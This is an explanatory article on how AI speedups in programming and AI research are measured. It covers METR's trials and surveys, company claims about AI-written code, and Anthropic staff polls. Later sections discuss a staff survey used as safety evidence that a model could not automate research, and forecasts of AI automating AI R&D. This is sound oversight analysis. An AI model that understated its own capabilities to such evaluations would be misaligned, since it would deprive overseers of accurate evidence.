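# Self-reported and measured AI speedups in software and research work

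## What a speedup is and how it can be measured

Programmers and AI researchers now do much of their work with AI systems that write code, and companies, economists and research groups have tried to find out how much faster this makes them. The usual measure is the speedup, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speedup of 2x means the task takes half as long with AI, and a figure below 1x means it takes longer.

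Claimed speedups are large, but measured ones have been much smaller. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that in spring 2026 staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated their own speedup at around 4x, while technical workers in METR's wider survey estimated theirs at around 2x. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

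This gap exists partly because the trial used tools from the first half of 2025, and the models of 2026 are far stronger. The figures also describe different things, which explains another part of the gap.

### Five quantities

Companies often report code share, the fraction of new code that they credit to AI, and they choose how to count it. Code share does not measure speedup. A programmer who lets AI write every line but spends all the hours saved checking those lines has a code share of 100% and a speedup of 1x. Code share also cannot exceed 100%, so it has limited room to rise once AI writes most of the code, even if output keeps growing. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, judges that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when each contributor was producing about 2.5 times as many lines as in 2021–2024. Two quarters later the multiple was 8, so output per person had roughly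 tripled.

A speedup is defined in terms of time per task, which can be measured as either hands-on time or elapsed time. The two differ when a programmer gives a job to a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision, and does something else while it runs. Some developers in a second METR trial, which began in August 2025, found it hard to report their hours for this reason. METR (2026) considers the timings unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

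Amount of output means the number of lines of code, finished tasks or pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base, which other programmers usually review before merging). These are easy to count, but AI can increase their number without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues point out that code can grow wordier while doing the same job, and that developers can split one pull request into several. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* describes a developer who writes ten pull requests in a day, nine of them minor documentation updates and one a critical infrastructure change. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) treats Anthropic's count of merged pull requests per engineer as a measure of volume, which is looser than productivity.

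Value gain is how much more useful work a person delivers with AI. In its survey of 349 technical workers, METR defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Value gain is closer to what an employer wants to know than any count of lines of code, but vaguer. METR concedes that respondents find it harder to think about than speed.

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which a company's models improve. It depends on computing power as well as staff, so faster staff raise the pace by less than their own speedup. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety organization, gives a best guess that AI progress would go about 1.75x as fast if each employee really worked 4x faster. The same distinction probably explains an apparent contradiction from 2026. Anthropic wrote in April that AI had left it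 "well short of" a doubled pace of progress, while Kwa inferred from the company's code counts that coding agents had probably more than doubled what one of its researchers gets done.

To show that AI is speeding up its research, a company has to show that its models are improving faster and that AI is the reason. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Anthropic's safety policy includes both requirements in its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation of research, rather than extra computing power, must be a plausible cause. The first requirement alone leaves a lot of room for judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated roughly a doubling on well-defined tasks, but *AI Is Speeding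 Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks.

### Converting percentages into speedups

Many studies report a time change, the percentage by which AI lengthens (+) or shortens (−) a task. The conversion is

speedup = 1 / (1 + time change)

with the percentage written as a decimal. A task that takes 19% longer has a speedup of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. One that takes 20% less time has a speedup of 1/0.80, or 1.25x, and 50% less time gives 2x. The scale stretches at the far end: 80% less time is 5x, and 90% less is 10x, so a small difference in time saved between two very fast tasks looks dramatic as a multiple. "20% faster" is also ambiguous. Read as a rate it means 1.2x, which saves about 17% of the time.

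The sign of a reported speedup causes more confusion than the arithmetic. Some reports write a gain as a negative number because they measure the change in time taken. METR gives one result of its second trial as "a speedup of -18%", which means 18% less time, or 1.22x. In a note on how AI changes the mix of tasks people do, METR (2026) writes a gain of 1.33x as +33%. A plus sign therefore marks a loss in one METR publication and a gain in another, so readers have to check whether the percentage refers to time or to output. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that calling a change in time a speedup is "a mild abuse of language".

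Averaging the speedups on individual tasks can show a gain even when the work took longer overall. Suppose that two tasks each take an hour by hand, and that with AI one takes half an hour and the other two hours. The individual speedups are 2x and 0.5x, which average 1.25x, but the total time rises from two hours to two and a half, a speedup of 0.8x. To measure the speedup on a whole body of work, it is safer to compare total times.

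### The comparison nobody observes

A speedup is the ratio of the time a task would have taken without AI to the time it took with AI. A programmer who has just fixed a bug with AI cannot go back and fix the same bug for the first time without it. Every speedup claim therefore depends on some way of estimating the time without AI, which is called the counterfactual.

Survey respondents have to imagine the week without AI. Their estimates call for caution, since participants in the 2025 trial misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. An analyst with company records can use last year's output instead, but staff, projects and tools will have changed since then. Comparing today's AI users with today's non-users can also mislead, because people use AI on the tasks it handles well, and enthusiasts may differ from non-users in skill or in the kind of work they do. Distortions that arise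 when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out are called selection effects.

A randomized trial randomly assigns tasks or people to two groups, only one of which allows AI use. With enough tasks or people, the groups will be about equally difficult or skilled on average, including in ways that no researcher thought to record, so a difference in time between them is evidence about the effect of AI. In the 2025 trial, developers described each task before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on it. If they had defined the tasks afterwards, they could have divided the work differently in the two conditions. The trial measured the effect of permission to use AI, because developers in the AI condition were free to work without it.

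Randomization balances only the tasks and people that enter the study. In METR's second trial, many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand, and randomization cannot correct for those missing tasks. The meaning of a measured speedup also depends on what the comparison group uses. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8x over working with the older model. This design does not measure the speedup over working without AI.

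Trials normally report a 95% confidence interval around their estimate. If researchers ran the same study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. In practice, one can read the interval as the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the 2025 trial, it ran from a 2% to a 39% increase in time, which is a speedup of 0.98x to 0.72x. The interval excludes zero change, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown, but the size of the slowdown remains quite uncertain.

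The second trial's results were less clear. Among developers who had returned from the first trial, METR estimated a time change of −18%, with a confidence interval from −38% to +9%. This is equivalent to a speedup of 1.22x, with a range from 0.92x to 1.61x. For new recruits, the estimate was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both intervals include zero, but the one for returning developers also includes a speedup of 1.6x, so the results don't show that AI made no difference. Confidence intervals also account only for random sampling error. METR believes that developers with high hopes for AI stayed away from the second trial, which lowered its estimates of the gain. This kind of bias can put the true value outside the interval.

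### Speed against value

Even with exact timing, anyone measuring a speedup has to choose which tasks to time. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it does not matter much to the project.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and, before AI, spent all of them on a core project. Now the researcher spends 2 hours having AI build a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The other 38 hours go to the core project, where AI makes work 1.1x faster, so they produce what used to take 41.8 hours. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 40 + 41.8 = 81.8 hours, so the researcher can honestly report a speedup of about 2x. But the core project advanced only 4.5% more than it would have in a week without AI.

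The 2x figure compares the time spent on the tasks in the week with AI to the time the same tasks would have taken without it. That includes 40 hours for the dashboard, which the researcher would never have spent. The week without AI consisted of 40 hours of core work and no dashboard. With AI, that work takes 36.4 hours, a speedup of 1.1x. The 4.5% figure counts only the core work done in the week with AI, so it assigns no value to the dashboard.

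The value gain depends on how much the dashboard is worth. If it is as useful as 10 hours of core work without AI, the week produces the equivalent of 51.8 such hours, a gain of 1.3x. A researcher who spends time sensibly will build the dashboard only if it is worth more than another two hours of core work with AI, which would produce as much as 2.2 hours without AI. At that minimum, the gain is 1.1x. For a gain of 2x, the dashboard would have to be worth the full 40 hours.

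*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the general version: the speedup on old tasks is at most the value gain, which is at most the speedup on new tasks. Economists know the result from cost-of-living indices, where shoppers switch toward whatever has become cheaper, so the answer depends on whether one prices the old basket or the new one. The gap between the two speedups widens as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. In an example from METR, an engineer divides the day between documents and pull requests, and the value of the day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. If AI makes pull requests 2x faster, the speedup is 1.33x on the old tasks and 1.5x on the new ones. If it makes them 5x faster, the speedup is 1.67x on the old tasks and 3x on the new ones, and the value gain is 2.24x.

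The extreme case is what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. *Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its two authors, who began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one at the first attempt. AI cut the work from months to minutes, but the author had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were not worth much. Cunningham and Whitfill show that for tasks like these, the time saved can overstate the value gained by an arbitrarily large factor.

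The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. If the dashboard turns out to be useless, the researcher's value gain is 1.045x, below even the speedup on old tasks. METR's survey results differ in the direction the theory predicts, with respondents reporting a median speedup of 3x and median value gains between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question's wording.

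No single kind of evidence covers all five quantities. The table lists what each kind measures and the source of its baseline for work without AI.

| Kind of evidence | Quantity | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Company counts of AI-written code | Code share | None |
| Surveys and staff polls | Time per task or value gain, as workers perceive it | The respondent's own guess |
| Randomized trials that time tasks described in advance | Time per task | Tasks that chance put in the no-AI group |
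| Randomized trials that count pull requests or finished tasks | Amount of output | People whom chance left without the tool |
| Records of code written and merged | Amount of output | Earlier periods, or colleagues who use AI less |
| Economic models | Value gain, which they infer from time or output | Assumptions about how different tasks combine |
| Outside investigation of an AI company | Pace of AI progress | The company's own earlier trend |

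## Company statements about how much code AI writes

Since late 2024, large AI companies have regularly announced what fraction of their code AI writes. The figures have climbed from about a quarter to more than three quarters in under two years. But the companies count different things and often don't say how they count.

### Google

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, gave the first widely quoted figure on an earnings call in October 2024, when he said that AI wrote more than a quarter of all new code at Google (Fortune, 2024). He added that the code is "then reviewed and accepted by engineers" (Futurism).

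Google's engineers had reported a higher share four months earlier, writing in a June 2024 post on the company's research blog that AI completed half of all code characters. They divided the number of characters programmers accepted from autocomplete suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones programmers typed by hand. This formula excludes code that programmers paste in or produce with older code-generating tools. If Pichai's count included such code, that could explain why his figure was only a quarter of new code.

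*Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by April 2025 Pichai put the share at around 30%. That month he also described it more loosely, as the share of checked-in code that involved engineers accepting AI suggestions. Under that description, a code change might count even if AI wrote only part of it.

Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Most of that increase seems to have come after 4 February 2026, when Alphabet's finance chief still put the share at about 50%, according to Tech4Gamers' *CEO Of Google Announces That AI Now Generates 75% Of Its New* (2026). Google CEO Sundar Pichai announced the 75% figure on 22 April. A jump of 25 points in eleven weeks could mean that Google's coding agents improved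 quickly, or that the two executives counted AI-generated code differently.

In June 2025, Pichai said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* that the increase in Google's engineering velocity from AI was a more important number than code share. Google estimated this increase at 10%, so it believed its engineers were working about 1.1x as fast when AI had a hand in about 30% of new code. Pichai said velocity was hard to measure, but Google had no reason to understate it.

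In October 2026 Pichai abandoned the percentage of code written by AI as a measure. Dominguez (2026), in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*, quotes him calling the number "meaningless", since AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch. Pichai instead reported that rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change that has already gone in, fell by a third in the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model. A fall in rollbacks is evidence about quality, which the percentage does not measure. But four weeks is a short period, and Pichai was comparing it with earlier weeks, when engineers may have been doing different work.

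Many Google engineers are less enthusiastic than management about the company's AI coding tools. A Chinese news report, 环球网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026), summarizes a June 2026 article by 404 Media in which they disputed how useful the tools are in practice.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at a Meta conference on 29 April 2025 that software had written maybe 20% or 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Taken literally, this is a much bigger claim than Google's, because a repository holds years of old code as well as new code. Nadella was probably speaking loosely. "Software" could also include code generators much older than language models.

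In October 2025, OpenAI announced that nearly all its engineers used its coding agent, Codex, and that they were merging 70% more pull requests each week. The 70% figure measures output rather than the share of code written by AI, and it has the usual weaknesses of pull request counts.

Meta's figure is a target for 2026, when the company wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed (saved to its shared record). Semafor describes this as a level similar to Google's, but it need not be. If all engineers commit the same amount of code and those outside the 65% use no AI, Meta could reach the target with a company-wide share of about 49%, which is 65% of 75%. Some engineers will also use AI to comply with the target, which changes what the resulting figure means.

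### The forecast of 90%

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most famous prediction about how much code AI would write on 10 March 2025. According to the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said "we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

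In the same answer, Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as people had to do those parts, but he did not predict that programmers would become ten times faster or that companies would stop needing them. He thought AI would later take over those parts too.

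Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and for many people who use its models. He also called it a weak criterion and complained that people had taken it to mean 90% of software engineers would no longer be needed.

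Whether Amodei's prediction came true at Anthropic depends on which code is counted. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but Anthropic explains that this includes scripts and experimental code. Claude's share of code merged into production, which runs the company's products and systems, was "more than 80%" in May 2026, eight months after the latest date in Amodei's predicted range. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its system for attributing lines to Claude misses some of them, and the remaining lines include code generated by other programs rather than written by people.

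Outside Anthropic, the shares were far lower. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That wording raises AI's share because it counts code that a person wrote with substantial help. Even Google, which builds its own models, had reached only about 50% by the fall.

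Amodei's 90% forecast was wrong by a wide margin for programming in general but roughly right for Anthropic, though perhaps some months early. His twelve-month forecast also failed when measured by production code, because AI's share would have had to be close to 100% by March 2026.

### Eight times as much merged code

Anthropic made a stronger claim in the same post, which Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) dates to 4 June 2026. The company wrote that its typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This multiple compares current output with output before coding agents, which the share of code written by AI does not do.

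The post's introduction compares the present with 2021–2025, while its main text uses 2024 as the baseline. Kwa takes the baseline to be 2021–2024, which is nearly the same as using 2024 alone because Anthropic reports that lines merged per engineer stayed constant over those four years. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, since output began to climb that year.

The 8x figure is an average per active contributor, which Anthropic's chart defines as "a distinct author in the trailing twelve months". Someone who merged a single change eleven months ago still counts. The average can therefore shift when the mix of contributors changes, even if regular contributors work as before. It would fall if salespeople started making small changes with Claude, and rise if occasional programmers stopped contributing and dropped out of the count, though Kwa thinks a large distortion from such dropouts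 is unlikely. The average is also weak evidence about what Anthropic calls the "typical engineer", because a few people running many agents could account for much of the increase.

The multiple rose from 2.5x in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 5.8x in the first quarter of 2026 and 8x in the second, increases of 132% and 38%. Anthropic published the last figure almost four weeks before the quarter ended, so the multiple for the full quarter would have been higher if output was still rising.

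Some of the increase may come from wordier code. In the 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without permission to use AI. Kwa calculates that their changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing Anthropic's 8x by 1.83 gives 4.4x, but this is only a rough correction because the trial's models were much older than the ones Anthropic used in 2026. Kwa also argues that wordiness cannot explain most of the later growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the multiple was 2.5x and newer models don't seem to be much wordier. The argument is good, but it assumes that programmers kept reading what they merged. Kwa admits that people who no longer have time to read the code might let it bloat.

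Anthropic calls 8x "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and Kwa's best guess for the gain in research output from coding agents is about 2.5x. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. That removes one motive for padding, but staff can still produce a lot of code because writing it has become easy.

### Why a 90% code share does not mean a tenfold speedup

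Having AI write 90% of the code would make the work ten times faster only if typing code were the programmer's whole job and the AI's code took up none of the programmer's time.

Code editors were completing names and standard phrases for programmers long before language models existed. When AI supplies those same characters, its share of the code rises, but the programmer saves hardly any time.

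Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them (the half that Kwa assumes for AI researchers) writing 1,000 lines of code. AI then writes 900 of those lines, which cuts the engineer's coding time to 2 hours. If nothing else changed, the week's work would take 22 hours, a speedup of 1.8x. But the engineer also has to instruct the AI and check its output. If that takes 6 hours, the work takes 28 hours and the speedup is 1.4x. Even if the code took no time, the other 20 hours of work would limit the speedup to 2x.

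The engineer uses the 12 spare hours to have AI write another 2,000 lines of small tools and extra tests that nobody would have written by hand. Output triples to 3,000 lines, and AI's share of the code rises from 90% to 97%. The speedup on the original work is still 1.4x, and the gain in value depends on what the extra code is worth.

Code that AI writes but people would never have written by hand can be worth very little. Kwa mentions that colleagues at METR have used AI to build a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. But some of this code is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, so probably no one would have made them.

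Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as staff produce more code. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. In response, Anthropic has Claude read every proposed change before it can merge. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website.

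### Adoption and commercial interest

The counts are good evidence that programmers have adopted AI. Engineers have to maintain the code they merge, and they would not have let AI's share of it rise from a few percent to over 80% in about fifteen months if most of the AI-written code had failed. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026. The counts are also more useful for tracking change within one company than for comparing companies, provided the company keeps its counting rule fixed. Anthropic's figures are the most informative because the company explains what it counts and names some of the errors.

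These companies also sell the tools they are praising. Pichai gave his first figure on a call with investors. At the time, Fortune reported, critics were accusing technology companies of promoting the benefits of huge AI spending without showing any effect on productivity or savings. Google announced the 75% figure at a conference for its cloud customers. It also claimed that engineers and AI agents had finished a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year before. Semafor called such claims "pretty impossible to fact-check".

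Pichai (2026) promoted a product more directly in the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, telling investors that Antigravity, a coding product that Google sells, had "completely accelerated" the company's own work. His example was a Chrome browser team that was "on track" to finish a two-year job in three months. This eightfold speedup was a projection for one project that Google chose, and its baseline was a planned schedule, which may have included slack.

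Anthropic has the same commercial interest, because it sells Claude Code and a report that its own engineers rely on the product is good advertising. But in its June post, Anthropic also uses the code counts to warn that AI may soon help build its own successors, and to argue that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development.

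## Surveys and staff polls on how much faster people feel

Companies can ask workers how much time AI saves them, which code counts cannot show. At Anthropic, the typical answer rose from about a 1.5x speedup in August 2025 to about 12x in October 2026. Technical workers elsewhere report smaller gains, and some of the people who report the largest gains are almost certainly overstating them.

### Anthropic's polls of its own staff

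In each of the polls below, Anthropic's staff estimated how much the company's models helped them.

| Date | Respondents | Model | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Mean 1.5x |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median about 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026 | 16 staff | Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
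| April 2026 | About 130 technical staff | Claude Mythos Preview | Geometric mean about 4x |
| October 2026 | Staff in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service | Best internal model | About 12x |

The polls differ in respondents, questions and type of average, so the growth from row to row is only a rough guide.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked its staff how much they used Claude and how much it raised their productivity. On average, they reported using it in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. Within a given kind of task, such as debugging, people reported spending slightly less time but producing considerably more. Some reported large time savings, while others said they spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its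 code.

Anthropic recruited about half of these respondents through posts on Slack and the rest by messaging 207 people on 20 teams, of whom 31% replied. It acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to answer, and that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because the survey was not anonymous. To support the result, Anthropic notes that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. But that also measures volume, so it cannot confirm that people produced 50% more value.

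The next three results come from system cards, documents in which Anthropic describes a new model's abilities and risks. The surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were so small that one answer can noticeably change the mean. For Opus 4.6, answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x. If only one of the 16 people said 8x, leaving that person out would lower the mean from 2.5x to about 2.2x.

In the interview with Patel that same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, estimated that coding models provided a "total factor speed up" of maybe 15% to 20%, up from 5% six months before. That is 1.15x to 1.2x, much lower than the staff's median of 2x. Both estimates could be right, because Amodei seems to have been describing the company's whole effort, including work that coding models barely affect.

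Anthropic asked technical staff how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about 4x, up from an ordinary mean of 2.5x for Opus 4.6. A few huge answers raise the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n answers) less than the ordinary mean. The geometric mean also never exceeds the ordinary mean, so the rise would have been at least as large if Anthropic had used the same average both times. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the better model, since Anthropic asked 16 people the first time and about 130 the second.

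The October figure of 12x deserves the least weight. At that speed, work that filled a 40-hour week without AI would take three hours and twenty minutes. A speedup that large is believable for many single tasks, but much less so for a whole job that includes meetings, decisions and waiting for experiments.

Another survey from the same month also suggests that 12x is high for ordinary work. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 59% of Anthropic's staff said that a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, a speedup of at least 4x. Only 26% of US adults who use AI at work said the same. So about four in ten of Anthropic's staff did not report even a 4x speedup on the tasks where AI helps most. Some of them may have had non-technical jobs or used weaker models than the people in the Slack polls, which would explain part of the difference.

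### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed technical workers from many organizations. The largest group was 129 academics and doctoral students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, respondents had programmed for 12 years and had used coding agents for seven months. Half of them regularly used Claude Code.

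METR found most participants through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), academic directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts, so they were not a random sample of programmers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though its staff and contacts responded far more often. About 70% of participants were paid, $200 on average. METR warns that people who complete a survey like this may have thought a lot about AI or hold unusual views on it.

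METR asked one question about speed, and the median answer was 3x. It asked about value gain in three ways:

- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have delivered without AI?

The medians for these three questions lay between 1.4x and 2x.

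The months question and the fraction question gave noticeably different results, though they should have matched. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should also say that one month without AI would have produced half the value. Wording alone can therefore change the median. METR had also expected higher numbers from the question about copies, because dividing a job among several people wastes some effort, but it found no clear sign of this.

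METR also asked one of the value questions about the past and the future. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027, so respondents expected the gain to grow more slowly over the next year than they remembered it growing over the past year. The March 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's trial believed they had at around that time, although the trial measured a slowdown. Respondents may be accurately remembering a mistaken impression.

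METR checked the answers for signs of carelessness, such as working hours that added up to 150% or more, or longer experience with coding agents than with AI tools of any kind. Only about a third of the 359 responses had no such problems, but METR dropped only the 10 that had many. The choice of cut-off has little effect on most results, though METR notes that it can shift the median for speed. Answers to the three value questions correlated moderately. These checks can catch careless answers but not an error that most respondents share.

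METR also tried to test whether people behave as if AI doubled the value of their work. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because an AI model estimated the salaries, some people offered more than their entire pay, and employers rather than employees receive most of the benefit when someone gets more done.

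METR's staff reported lower value gains than any other group in the survey. They know the organization's research on how people misjudge AI's effect, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this knowledge made their answers more accurate. If so, most of the other answers were too high. But METR's staff may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR reviewed each case in detail. Two had public results that METR could check, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. Two others described feats that did not match METR's sense of what coding agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. METR did not confirm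 a tenfold value gain for any of the seven. But they made up only 2% of the sample, and METR picked them because their answers were extreme, so the review is weak evidence about the many people who answered 2x.

### What can inflate the answers

METR (2026) cites the gap between believed and measured speedups in the 2025 trial as a reason to distrust the very high speedups that some developers reported during its second trial. Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, but METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared estimates with measurements for the same people. It showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed, but finding out why requires other evidence.

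The best-supported explanation is that people count extra work as saving all the time it would have taken by hand. In the August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so this extra work made up about 16% of everything they did, or about six hours of a 40-hour week if their estimates referred to time. Such work also appears in usage records, where Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as small fixes that people say they would normally put off.

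METR suspects that extra work has inflated the answers to Anthropic's surveys. The gap between speed and value gain in METR's own survey fits this explanation but was smaller than METR had expected. Extra work may inflate the answers less than METR thought, or respondents may have found it hard to separate speed from value.

There is also direct evidence that vague questions are a problem. METR's respondents gave inconsistent answers to two questions that should have matched, even though METR worded both carefully. A question about "productivity" is more open to interpretation, since one person may think of hours saved and another of the amount of code produced. Vague wording lets people choose the most flattering interpretation, though it doesn't necessarily push answers upward.

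Selective memory and novelty have less evidence behind them. Someone with a new model may think first of the tasks that used to take up their week and now take minutes, and overlook the tasks that take up their week now. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff credited it with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. But Anthropic focused on positive claims, so it was unlikely to find contributions that people had underrated.

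To test for a novelty effect, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same model again months later. METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants, but by then most will have switched to newer models.

Loyalty to their employer could also lead staff to overstate their gains, a risk Anthropic acknowledges. In spring 2026, its staff reported gains of about 4x, while METR's respondents reported a median of 3x for speed. This difference is not good evidence of bias, because Anthropic's staff were rating an unreleased model stronger than anything most of METR's respondents could use. METR would like AI companies to run a survey like its own, which would at least remove differences in wording.

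### A staff survey as safety evidence

Anthropic also used a staff survey to argue, in a February 2026 risk report, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested mainly on the opinions of 16 staff members because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

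METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes both the survey and Anthropic's use of it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero, yet a 45% chance is far too high to support a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for a larger sample and more neutral wording.

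Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked these five what they meant, but did not contact the people whose answers implied low risk. It reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

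Anthropic then wrote that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them never answered the question directly. In the summary it published in May 2026, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct the error.

METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research, and there were no public reports of the model doing so in any key field.

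The errors in this survey probably go in the opposite direction from those in the productivity polls. Staff could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to help rule out a dangerous capability, and METR thinks this may have led them to understate what the model could do. Reporting a large productivity gain makes the company's product look good, but saying that the model could replace researchers would have made it harder to call the product safe.

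### What a true 4x would imply

After Anthropic published the 4x figure for Mythos Preview, Redwood Research complained that nobody outside the company could tell what it meant. The strongest reading is that AI helped Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had worked four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. This is a claim about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output. A weaker reading is that the tasks people did last week would have taken four times as long without AI, including tasks they took on only because AI had made them less work.

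Redwood estimated what the strong reading would mean for the pace of AI progress. It assumes that progress in research is proportional to

(researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

With an uplift of 4x and no extra computing power, research goes about 2.15x as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to this research and the other third to larger training runs, which do not speed up when staff do. The overall pace is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75x. The exponent used to convert uplift into research speed is a guess, and Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for researcher uplift, which would put the overall pace between 1.3x and 2.1x.

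A true 4x would also have meant that AI was closer to taking over AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI models, than Redwood had believed. The post's median forecast for the automation of coding would have fallen from four years away to about 1.3, and its median forecast for AI that matches people at AI R&D from five years away to about 2.5. Most of that change would have come from learning how capable the models already were, and only a little from the faster progress.

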